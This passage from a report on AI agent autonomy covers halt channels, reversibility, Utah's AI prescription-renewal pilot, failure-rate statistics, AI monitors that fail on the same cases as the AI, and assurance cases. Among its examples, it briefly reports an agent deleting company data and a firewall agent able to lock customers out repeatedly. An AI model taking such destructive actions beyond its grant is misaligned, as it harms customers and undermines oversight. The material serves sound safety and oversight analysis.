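Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels for halting an agent. One might be a stop button on the analyst's screen, and another might let the network team cancel the agent's access to the firewall. If each channel fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail at once only 0.25% of the time. But if both rely on a login service that is down 2% of the time, they fail at once at least 2% of the time, which is at least eight times as often.

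Halting must also reduce what the agent can do, and it must not give attackers a new way in. An emergency account with unlimited powers would do so if an intruder could steal its password. An attacker might also use the halt itself to switch off the company's defences.

Kang and colleagues have not tested these requirements in a working security centre. The company also sets its own time budget, so it can choose one that is easy to meet. The budget starts only when the rollback begins, so a two-minute rollback meets it even if the customer has already been locked out for four hours.

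### A reversal script for every action

Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, propose an AI system for security operations. Before acting, the system writes a script to undo each action it proposes and attaches it to the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click. Irreversible actions, such as wiping data, require a person's approval. Administrators can also switch the whole system back to simple rule-based logging in under a minute.

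When the agent writes a script to reverse its action, an analyst working under pressure does not have to work out how to undo it, which should save time. But an agent that misunderstands the network may repeat the mistake in the script. The script can also become outdated if someone changes the firewall rules after the action. Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested how well and how quickly their system detects attacks, but they report no test of the reversal scripts.

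Their classification is also debatable. They count cutting off a user's live session as reversible, although the user can lose unsaved work. They also count disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although Kang and colleagues treat this as reversible within minutes. A company should therefore test each script on a copy of its own systems before it accepts the label "reversible".

### Is reversibility the most important criterion?

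Ghanem ranks reversibility above the other criteria for delegating an action. The best argument for this is that an undo can help against errors nobody foresaw, whereas a gate stops only what its detectors recognise. PocketOS got its data back even though nobody had expected an agent to delete it in this way.

But an action can be reversible and still do a lot of harm. If *h* is the harm per minute and *u* is the harm that nobody can undo, the total is

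harm = h × (time to notice + time to undo) + u

Suppose a wrong block costs a customer $20 a minute. If an analyst takes 15 minutes to notice it and two more to lift it, the customer loses $340 even if *u* is zero. Rolling back one minute faster saves $20, while noticing the error ten minutes sooner saves $200. An irreversible mistake, such as a wrong meeting reminder, may cost far less than either delay.

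The people harmed may also have no way to start a rollback themselves. Car rental companies that depended on PocketOS could only wait for Railway to restore the data. At Knight, the faulty orders moved share prices, and the SEC found that this gave some other traders worse prices. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but this did not compensate those traders.

Many small errors can also add up to a loss that nobody can reverse. Knight's trades that morning were for about 100 shares on average and cost the firm an average of about $115 each, but four million of them cost $460 million. The firewall agent's grant has a similar weakness. It allows fifty one-hour blocks a day, so the agent could block the same address 24 times in a row and lock a customer out for a whole day without exceeding any limit. The grant also needs a limit for each address. Kang and colleagues describe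 a scenario in which an agent locks out a whole organisation, and the failures they list include the lack of a cap on how much one action can affect.

Reversibility is therefore too broad to rank first by itself. Ghanem's definition already includes how quickly someone can undo an action. A company should also record what harm remains afterwards, who can start the undo and how many errors it can reverse at once. It can often improve these cheaply. If the page shown to a blocked customer includes the duty analyst's telephone number, the customer might call after three minutes. If lifting the block takes two more minutes, the loss falls from $340 to $100.

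## How much evidence is needed before and after release

A pharmacy can cancel a wrongly renewed prescription until the patient collects it, but nobody can undo a swallowed dose. An organisation that wants an AI system to renew prescriptions on its own therefore needs some evidence before release. Other evidence can come only from real patients, so the organisation also has to decide how closely to check the first renewals and when to check fewer.

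### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system built by Doctronic, a health technology company, would renew prescriptions for its residents. The law normally allows only licensed professionals to do this, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a limited time to let a company test a product. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although the title includes the word "Draft", the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

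The action class is limited to renewing a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The list of eligible drugs contains about 190, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is incomplete, because the list includes the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests for patients who take either drug.

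A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle.
2. The system looks the prescription up in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
3. The AI asks about the condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the order goes to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. Otherwise the case goes to a physician.

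The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can refer any renewal to one. The agreement reduces the amount of physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the order |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

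In phase two, a mistake can reach a patient before any physician has seen it.

Doctronic had little evidence about renewals before the launch. Its proposal cites its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new complaint belongs to a different action class from renewing an old prescription. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Perrone (2026), *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that Utah should have demanded data on refills first.

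### 250 patients or 250 per drug class?

Reports disagree about the size of phase one. Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals for each category of medication, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports 250 for each drug class. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today the same, in an article reposted as Awesome Capital's *Utah Medical Board Wants AI Doctor Program 'Immediately Suspended'* (2026).

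The agreement requires advance review for "the first 250 patients processed through the system", which means 250 in total. The spokesperson may have had a stricter practice in mind, since the AI office can amend the plan in writing, but the signed text doesn't require one.

The drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 reviews for each would come to at least 2,250. With 250 patients in total, physicians might see very few cases involving the riskier drugs. If 4% of patients take a blood thinner, phase one would include only ten of them.

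Phase two has a similar discrepancy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

### Did physicians agree in 91% or 97% of cases?

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. The sample was small, but for 1,000 requests the published percentages would work out as follows:

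| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommends renewal** | **720** |
| The first physician agrees | 655 |
| The first physician wants more information, but a second would renew | 43 |
| Neither physician would renew on the information available | 22 |
| **AI escalates** | **280** |
| The physician finds the escalation appropriate | 193 |
| The physician finds it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. Both rates are correct, but the 91% is the better measure of agreement because the second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, which could only raise the rate. A second review of the 655 renewals the first physician agreed with might have produced new objections.

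Some of the 9% probably reflects ordinary differences between doctors. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A physician in that position can easily overlook a question the AI never asked. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

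The agreement also lists how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark, but sets no pass mark. Utah set one for a second pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If both pilots count agreement the same way, Doctronic's 97% would miss even the first mark. Setting a pass mark beforehand makes it harder to accept whatever result follows as good enough.

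### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The members had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. A blood thinner that was safe in spring can be dangerous in autumn if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer.

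The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal, and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This is a good answer for phase one, but it does not address the board's objection to phase three, when at least 90% of renewals would go out without a physician reading them.

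In May the AI office addressed some of the objections in a memorandum, which proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposes conditions that someone can check, in response to a general worry about changed circumstances. Before renewing apixaban or two similar drugs, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer the patient to a physician if any answer was "yes". Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days.

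The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. It rates the reported disagreements between the AI and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Outside testers acting as attackers found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

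The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. In July, Perrone reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's original twelve-month term ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to twelve months.

### The rule of three

Suppose that all 250 cases in a first phase had gone perfectly. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a system that seldom fails will often get through 250 cases by luck. If each case fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failure in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

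(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3 / n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this *rule of three* to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 250 clean cases, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. If the next 1,000 are clean too, it falls to 3/1,250, or 0.24%. The approximation is too rough for the ten patients on blood thinners, but the exact calculation gives a bound of 26%, so ten clean cases provide almost no evidence about those drugs.

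One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. One failure in 250 cases gives an upper bound of 1.9%. Legion's AI could pass its first test with four disagreements in 250 requests, and its true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 3.6%.

The rule has three conditions that a pilot can easily break. The cases must be independent, and they aren't if one patient renews four drugs and the AI misunderstands that patient's kidney disease each time. The cases must also resemble later use, but Utah's AI office concedes that it doesn't know how the patients who choose the service differ from others. Finally, somebody has to notice every failure, but a drug may cause harm weeks after the review.

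### Rare and severe harms

Physicians can measure a disagreement rate of 9% with a few hundred cases. Fatal bleeding after a wrong renewal would be much rarer, and the number of clean cases needed grows in proportion. The last column applies if physicians review only a random 10% of renewals, the upper end of Utah's phase three:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean reviewed cases needed | Renewals needed at 10% sampling |
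|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |

A company will also probably see a clean record even if a small share of renewals are dangerous. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 250 has a 78% chance of containing no dangerous ones.

A pilot of this size therefore can't establish through case review that rare, severe harms are rare enough. Removing flecainide does more to prevent such harms than another few hundred reviews, because the AI can then no longer wrongly renew that drug. The state could also track outcomes directly, for example by counting hospital admissions for bleeding among all patients instead of a tenth of them. Some people on blood thinners bleed even when the prescription is right, so the state would need to compare these patients with similar ones whose doctors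 renewed the drug.

### What driverless miles can show

Driverless cars have a much longer record than AI prescribers. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated, in *Driving to Safety*, how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so the rule of three gives

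3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would have needed twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

Waymo has since driven almost that far in ordinary service. In November 2026 Fortune reported on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

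This is strong evidence about injuries, because injuries are common enough to count. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have produced about 208 injuries over the same distance. An 82% reduction would leave 37. Chance could plausibly shift that number to between about 26 and 51, which would make the reduction 75% to 88%. Waymo compares crashes on particular roads, so its actual numbers differ, and the choice of comparable drivers probably matters more than chance. But only a very large error in that choice would remove the whole advantage.

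The same miles provide much less evidence about deaths. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing that the cars are no worse. Showing that they cause 80% fewer deaths would take about 1.4 billion miles without one. Evaluators also have to decide whether to count a death that occurs when a speeding driver hits a driverless car stopped at a red light.

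A total also combines results from very different conditions. Waymo had this record when its cars drove into the construction closure on Route 101, and nobody could have predicted that from the record. Evidence for a grant should therefore be broken down by the conditions listed in its boundary, even though each part then contains fewer miles.

### When the AI and its monitor fail together

Most companies will put a monitor between the AI and the outside world, which should make harm rarer still. Suppose that the AI is wrong in 1 of every 100 actions, and that the monitor misses 1 error in 20. If the two fail independently, an error escapes in

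1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

of all actions. At 10,000 actions a day, that is five escapes.

But the monitor may fail on the same cases as the AI. The *coincident-failure ratio* is the actual rate of escapes divided by the rate expected if the AI and the monitor failed independently. If the ratio is 5, an error escapes in 1 action in 400, or 25 times a day. The monitor then misses a quarter of the AI's real errors, although it missed only a twentieth of the errors in its test. In this example the ratio cannot exceed 20, because at 20 the monitor misses every error.

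Ghanem's covariance formula for human reviewers works for monitors too. For a case *x*, let a(x) be the chance that the AI errs and m(x) the chance that the monitor would miss the error. Averaged over all cases,

P(escape) = E[a × m] = E[a] × E[m] + Cov(a, m)

With a ratio of 5, the escape rate is 0.0005 + 0.0020 = 0.0025. Four fifths of the escapes come from the covariance, so halving the AI's average error rate may help less than expected if the remaining errors are the ones the monitor can't detect. Littlewood and Miller (1989) pointed out that the covariance can also be negative. This happens when the monitor works best on the cases where the AI errs most, and fewer errors then escape than independence predicts.

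In the classic experiment, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written separately to the same specification at two universities and ran each on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same case far more often than independent failures would explain. Different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a four-option question would match only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues,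 2025) found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

Neither study gives a ratio that a company can apply to its own monitor, because both tested models that have since been replaced, and answering questions differs from approving actions. A company has to measure the ratio itself by running its monitor on actual errors the AI has made. If the monitor misses 10 of 40 errors, its miss rate is 25%, with a plausible range from 13% to 41%. If it missed 5% in the original test, the ratio is between about 2.5 and 8. This range is imprecise, but it excludes 1, the ratio expected if the monitor's misses were independent of the AI's errors.

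In Utah, the AI's interview can lead the AI and the reviewing physician to make the same error. If the AI doesn't ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the physician may not learn of them either. A third reader of the same interview would add little evidence, whereas a recent blood test would add more because it doesn't depend on what the AI asked.

The patient's full medical record could supply such tests, whereas Surescripts mainly shows which drugs the patient has collected. Utah's AI office considered requiring access to the record or, for patients without one, a free video appointment. It decided to recommend encouraging these steps rather than requiring them, because a requirement would exclude patients who have no accessible record and decline the appointment. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Excluding patients is a serious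 drawback, but it is a better reason to exempt low-risk drugs from the requirement than to exempt blood thinners.

### A simple monitor that may be perfect

There is a way to avoid the covariance altogether. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a system with two parts. Part A is complex and certainly contains faults, like an AI model. Part B is so simple that it may contain none, like a rule that stops every payment above €5,000. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a given case, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault at all. Then

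P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The argument has three steps:

1. Harm gets through only if A fails and B fails on the same case.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. Whether B is imperfect was settled when somebody built it, so a difficult case can make A more likely to fail but cannot make B more likely to contain a fault.

The last step removes the covariance because the probability that B is imperfect is the same for every case. An ordinary miss rate can rise on the same cases where the AI's error rate rises.

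If the AI is wrong in 1 action in 100 and engineers estimate a 1 in 10 chance of a fault in the rule, the bound is 1 in 1,000. That is already lower than the 1 in 400 that the learned monitor with a ratio of 5 let through. If a proof or exhaustive testing reduces the chance of a fault to 1 in 100, the bound falls to 1 in 10,000.

The bound of 1 in 1,000 averages over two possibilities. There is a 90% probability that the rule is perfect and no error it covers ever escapes, and a 10% probability that it has a fault and errors could escape as often as 1 in 100. The company therefore won't observe errors escaping at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The bound measures how confident the company can be before it knows which possibility is true.

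A rule is also "perfect" only at the job its specification describes. A rule that blocks any blood thinner without a kidney test from the past year could be perfect, but nobody can build a perfect rule for ensuring that every renewal is medically appropriate. The bound assumes that both probabilities are known, but an engineer who has misunderstood the task may be too optimistic about both. Littlewood and Rushby show that three estimates are enough to account for this link between the errors, under assumptions they consider plausible.

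The bound is most useful for severe harms that are too rare to measure in a pilot. Companies should use fixed rules for these harms wherever a precise rule exists, and use learned monitors for frequent, milder errors.

### Widening a grant in steps

Once a system has a clean record, the company can let it do more. The size of the next step should depend on how long the record is. If the company knows nothing else, and treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the chance that *n* clean cases are followed by *m* more is

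(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 250 clean cases, the chance that the next 250 are also clean is about 50%, and the chance that the next 1,000 are clean is only 20%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the general point that, without other evidence, a long run without failure gives only about an even chance of another run of the same length.

Utah's agreement takes the larger step, from 250 patients to 1,000. The formula's starting assumption is harsh, since nobody seriously thinks the AI is as likely to fail half the time as almost never. Physicians also check every renewal in phase two, so they would find most errors soon afterwards. The calculation still supports smaller steps, such as 250 patients, then 500, then 1,000, taken separately for each group of drugs. An allergy spray could move to later review while blood thinners stay in phase one.

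### Suspension, drift and expiry

Taking autonomy away should require much less evidence than granting it. The agreement lets the AI office end the pilot at any time for any reason, but it doesn't list any event that would automatically reduce the AI's freedom. It would be useful to add a rule that if two physicians judge a renewal dangerous, renewals of that drug go back to review before release until someone finds the cause. Patients would still get their medicine, so officials would have less reason to hesitate than if they had to close the whole pilot.

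Performance can also decline gradually, without any single alarming case, when guidelines change, a pharmacy database starts delivering records late, or patients with more complicated illnesses begin using the service. This is called *drift*, and it takes a long time to detect with small samples. Suppose the service renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians review 100 of them, and the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The physicians would find an average of two errors a month instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need to review about 800 cases, which would take eight months, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

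Reviewing more of the riskiest renewals shortens that time for the errors that matter most. The company can also watch for signs it can check without a physician, such as a sudden fall in the share of cases the AI escalates.

An expiry date deals with changes that no one notices. A grant that lasts until somebody objects can remain in force for years after the evidence for it is out of date. If the grant lapses after twelve months, its owner has to collect current evidence or accept that the system will go back to asking for approval. Utah's agreement follows this principle, since the company must request its one extension at least 30 days before the agreement ends.

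### Fresh evidence after a change

The agreement does not require an updated system to return to an earlier phase. Yet Doctronic's proposal describes continuously improving the AI by using clinical outcomes in its training. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. The system that enters phase two may therefore differ from the one physicians reviewed in phase one.

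Tuning of this kind affects the cases with the least evidence. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, but that figure doesn't cover the 28% of cases that it used to escalate, some of which a less cautious version would approve. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by Awesome Capital, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors make substantial changes after acceptance with less scrutiny than the original received.

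How much a company has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What the old record still supports | Fresh evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A new drug on the list | Renewals of the other drugs | Review before release for that drug |
| A less cautious threshold | Renewals that the old version would also have approved | Review of the newly approved cases |
| A new source of patient records | The interview, if nobody changed it | A comparison of old and new records for the same patients |
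| A new AI model | Fixed rules that nobody changed | A replay of past cases, then a new period of review before release |

A replay gives the new model old requests and compares its decisions with the old model's. If the two differ in 150 of 10,000 cases, physicians can concentrate on those 150. This takes little effort, but it doesn't reveal errors that both models make. The answers in those requests also come from interviews that the old model conducted, and the new model might have asked different questions and missed something the old one found. A replay can therefore shorten the new review period but shouldn't replace it.

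The new version should also start with few patients. If an update makes 1 renewal in 1,000 dangerous, releasing it to 500 patients with one renewal each produces an average of 0.5 dangerous renewals, compared with 10 if it is released to 10,000 patients.

### Does an old record say anything about an updated model?

A sceptic could go further and argue that the whole approach fails for AI because trained models, unlike bridges and valves, don't keep the same properties from one year to the next. Companies update their models every few months, so by the time a model has a long record, its successor has replaced it. The successor is a different system that could fail in new ways, so on this view developers must start collecting evidence again after every update.

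Evidence supports the objection. In Yang and colleagues' test, a stronger model made Claude Code's permission checker block far more legitimate actions, which nobody would have predicted from the earlier model's record. Waymo's 270 million miles also span several years of software changes, so they reflect the performance of a series of systems, not just the current one.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* offers a partial reply. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. The conservative version asks the assessor for one modest judgement, then assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor is confident to degree θ that the new model's failure rate is at most ε. The company wants to show that the rate is at most some larger number *b*. The worst case that fits this judgement puts probability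 θ on a rate of exactly ε, and the rest just above *b*. After *n* clean cases, the confidence that the rate is at most *b* is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1 renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, and ε is 1 in 10,000. The number of clean cases it needs depends on how confident it was at the start:

| Confidence before any new cases (θ) | Clean cases needed with the new model |
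|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 50% | 3,270 |

The rule of three, which uses no earlier evidence, requires about 3,000. Good grounds for confidence in the update can therefore reduce the work by two thirds or more, but 50% confidence does not reduce it at all.

The old record enters only through θ, and somebody also has to argue that the new model is at least as good, for example from the replay and a list of what changed. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied software that replaces an older version and is thought to be better. They found that simply using the old version's results as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is an improvement. So a company can't carry over its count of clean cases, but it may be able to justify a shorter count for the next version.

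A company's 90% confidence in a new AI model is often a guess, and a company that can't defend the number should start again from phase one. But a fixed rule protects equally well after every model update, provided that the update doesn't change the rule or its data. In Littlewood and Rushby's bound, an entirely unknown model has a p_A of 1, so the probability of harm that the rule covers is at most p_B, the probability that the rule contains a fault. If p_B is 1%, the company can be 99% confident that the new model won't cause that harm, even before the model has handled any cases.

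## The assurance case: joining the conditions in one argument

An assurance case, or *safety case* when it concerns safety, explains how pieces of evidence fit together, so that people can see where they leave gaps. Suppose Doctronic had a proven rule against renewing a blood thinner without a recent kidney test, 3,000 clean reviews and a rehearsed way of cancelling orders. It still could not conclude that physicians can stop checking renewals before they go out. The rule covers only one group of drugs, next year's patients may be sicker than those in the reviews, and cancelling an order helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

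*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a standard form for the main claim of an assurance case. The claim is that, throughout its life, a system used within its stated limits will do its job and pose no unacceptable risk. A case that covers the system only at release would therefore be incomplete.

### The parts of a case

A small case about the blood thinner apixaban is enough to show the parts:

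- *Claim*, a statement that is either true or false: no order for apixaban reaches a pharmacy without a kidney test from the past year.
- *Context*, the setting in which the claim applies: renewals in Utah by the current version of the system.
- *Evidence*: tests of the rule on recent, outdated and missing results, and a record of every route by which orders reach pharmacies.
- *Argument*, the reasoning from the evidence to the claim: every order passes through the rule, and the rule stops every order without a recent test.
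- *Assumption*, something the company accepts without proof: laboratories date their results correctly.
- *Defeater*, a specific reason for doubt: the database may store the date a result arrived instead of the date of the blood sample, so a 14-month-old sample could count as recent.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as an order that went out without a test. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, if the engineers tested the rule only on invented records with tidy dates, the rule may still work on real ones, but the test is poor evidence that it does.

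In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue that each step of a case should be deductive, meaning that its claim must be true if all the supporting statements are true. The apixaban argument meets this standard, but an argument from 1,000 sampled orders that all had a recent test would not, because another order might lack one. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that deductive steps can require more evidence. Here, the company has to show that *every* order passes through the rule, and in doing so it might discover that pharmacists can resubmit an old order by another route.

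Engineers often draw assurance cases in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). A rectangle contains a claim, which GSN calls a goal. Arrows lead down from it to a parallelogram, which states how the argument proceeds, and then to smaller claims. Each branch ends in a circle that names a piece of evidence. Context goes in a rounded box beside the claim, and ovals contain assumptions and justifications. For apixaban, the top rectangle would have two others below it, containing the claims "every order passes through the rule" and "the rule stops every order without a recent test". If the record of order routes is wrong, a reader can trace the arrows back up from its circle to find every claim that depended on it.

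### Checklists, test reports and certificates

A completed checklist records that somebody tested the kidney rule, asked a pharmacist and trained the staff, but it gives no reason to think these tasks are enough. A test report gives results for the cases somebody tried, and readers have to judge for themselves whether those cases resemble real use.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial run in which an agent screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A report on the 27 correct cases would not have revealed the misconfigured rule. An assurance case would have had to include a claim that the agent matches names however people write them, and evidence for it.

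Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that links one version of an agent to its test results and gives a verdict of "approved", "conditional" or "rejected". Software can check the verdict before it lets an agent run. But in their pilot, even the scenarios from their own method covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, so a bank would learn nothing about the rest from an "approved" verdict. An assurance case can include the certificate as evidence, but whoever writes the case must also explain why the untested requirements do not matter or who will test them.

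### SACE: safe inside the boundary and outside it

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a University of York method for building safety cases. Engineers define where the system will operate, identify what could go wrong there, and specify how it must behave to stay safe. They turn this into requirements, justify the design, look for new failures the design creates, and test the result. Each stage produces part of the argument, and engineers may return to an earlier stage because of what they find at a later one.

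The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. SACE divides it into one claim about operation inside the intended context and another about operation outside it. The division matters because many developers would be content to argue only the first, yet a system can leave its intended context while operating. A car can meet a sudden flood, and a farm robot cleared for rain but not snow may be working when the rain turns to sleet.

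To support the claim about operation outside the context, the engineers have to show three things:

1. The system recognises that it is leaving its context.
2. It has a strategy that keeps the risk acceptable once it is outside.
3. It remains safe while it crosses the boundary in either direction.

A system can recognise the boundary of its permitted conditions by an indirect sign. If a car may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain, it can use the sensor that sets its wipers to fast, provided the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the limit. A margin also helps. A drone that can fly safely in winds of up to 15 kilometres per hour might treat 12 as its limit, because its readings are noisy and arrive late. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to consider three kinds of error in each of four situations, which makes twelve cases for each boundary. The situations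 are approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, the system may recognise the boundary too early or too late, recognise it wrongly, or hold on to its conclusion for too short or too long a time.

Crossing the boundary can be dangerous even when the system recognises it correctly. An autonomous ship may hand control to its crew each time a channel narrows and take it back when the channel widens. If the ship hands over too late, it is already in water it cannot navigate alone, and if it hands over unexpectedly, the crew may not be ready. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily after taking over. A system should never *start* operating autonomously while it is outside its context.

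Prescription renewal has a version of this problem. The AI may renew apixaban for 90 days when every condition holds, and two weeks later the patient starts taking a painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding. The AI stayed within its boundary, but the patient is now taking apixaban under conditions in which the AI would not have renewed it. Recognising the boundary at renewal is therefore not enough. The company could limit such renewals to 30 days, or watch the prescription database for new drugs and have a physician call the patient, though the database would miss a painkiller bought without a prescription.

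SACE covers only the work before deployment, considers one system at a time, and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. For a renewal service, that definition may be the hardest of the omitted matters to settle.

### A worked case for prescription renewal

The case below is an illustration with example thresholds, not Utah's own case. The top claim is that *renewals of listed drugs are acceptably safe without prior physician review*. Its context is one version of the AI, one list of drugs, and patients in Utah. "Acceptably safe" means that fewer than 1 renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, and that serious harm is no more common than among similar patients whose doctors renew the same drugs. The case assumes that a clinician chose the original drug and dose correctly.

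| Subclaim | Evidence needed | A defeater | Observation that withdraws the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boundary:** the AI renews only listed drugs, at the dose now in force | Tests with changed, missing and conflicting prescriptions | The database receives a new dose several days late | One renewal at an outdated dose, or a database more than a day behind |
| **Monitoring:** staff learn of a dangerous pattern within a week | Trials with planted errors; records of past outages | The monitor reads only the AI's interview and cannot detect a question the AI never asked | No hospital data for more than two days |
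| **Per-action checks:** no order goes out unless every gate passes on current facts | Exhaustive tests of the rules; trials in which a fact changes just before sending | The patient does not mention a painkiller bought without a prescription | One order at a pharmacy without a matching record of passed gates |
| **Escalation:** a qualified physician decides each referred case before the patient runs out of the drug | Waiting times at peaks; audits of physicians' decisions | A safety warning about a common drug sends thousands of patients to physicians in one day | More than 1% of referred patients run out before a decision |
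| **Recovery:** staff can cancel a wrong order, or reach the patient within a day if it is too late to cancel | Timed rehearsals with pharmacies and patients | The patient has changed telephone number and has already taken a dose | A rehearsal that exceeds the time limit |
| **Reliability:** fewer than 1 renewal in 1,000 is dangerous | About 3,000 clean cases for each risk group, reviewed with the full medical record | The patients under review are healthier than those who join later | One renewal that two physicians judge dangerous |

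An observation in the last column can leave the claim unsupported without proving it false. If physicians find one dangerous renewal in 3,000, the 95% upper bound on the rate rises from 0.10% to about 0.16%. The true rate could still be below 1 in 1,000, but the record no longer supports that claim. The company would need about 1,700 more cases without a dangerous renewal to bring the bound back to 0.10%. Until then, renewals in that risk group should go to a physician before release.

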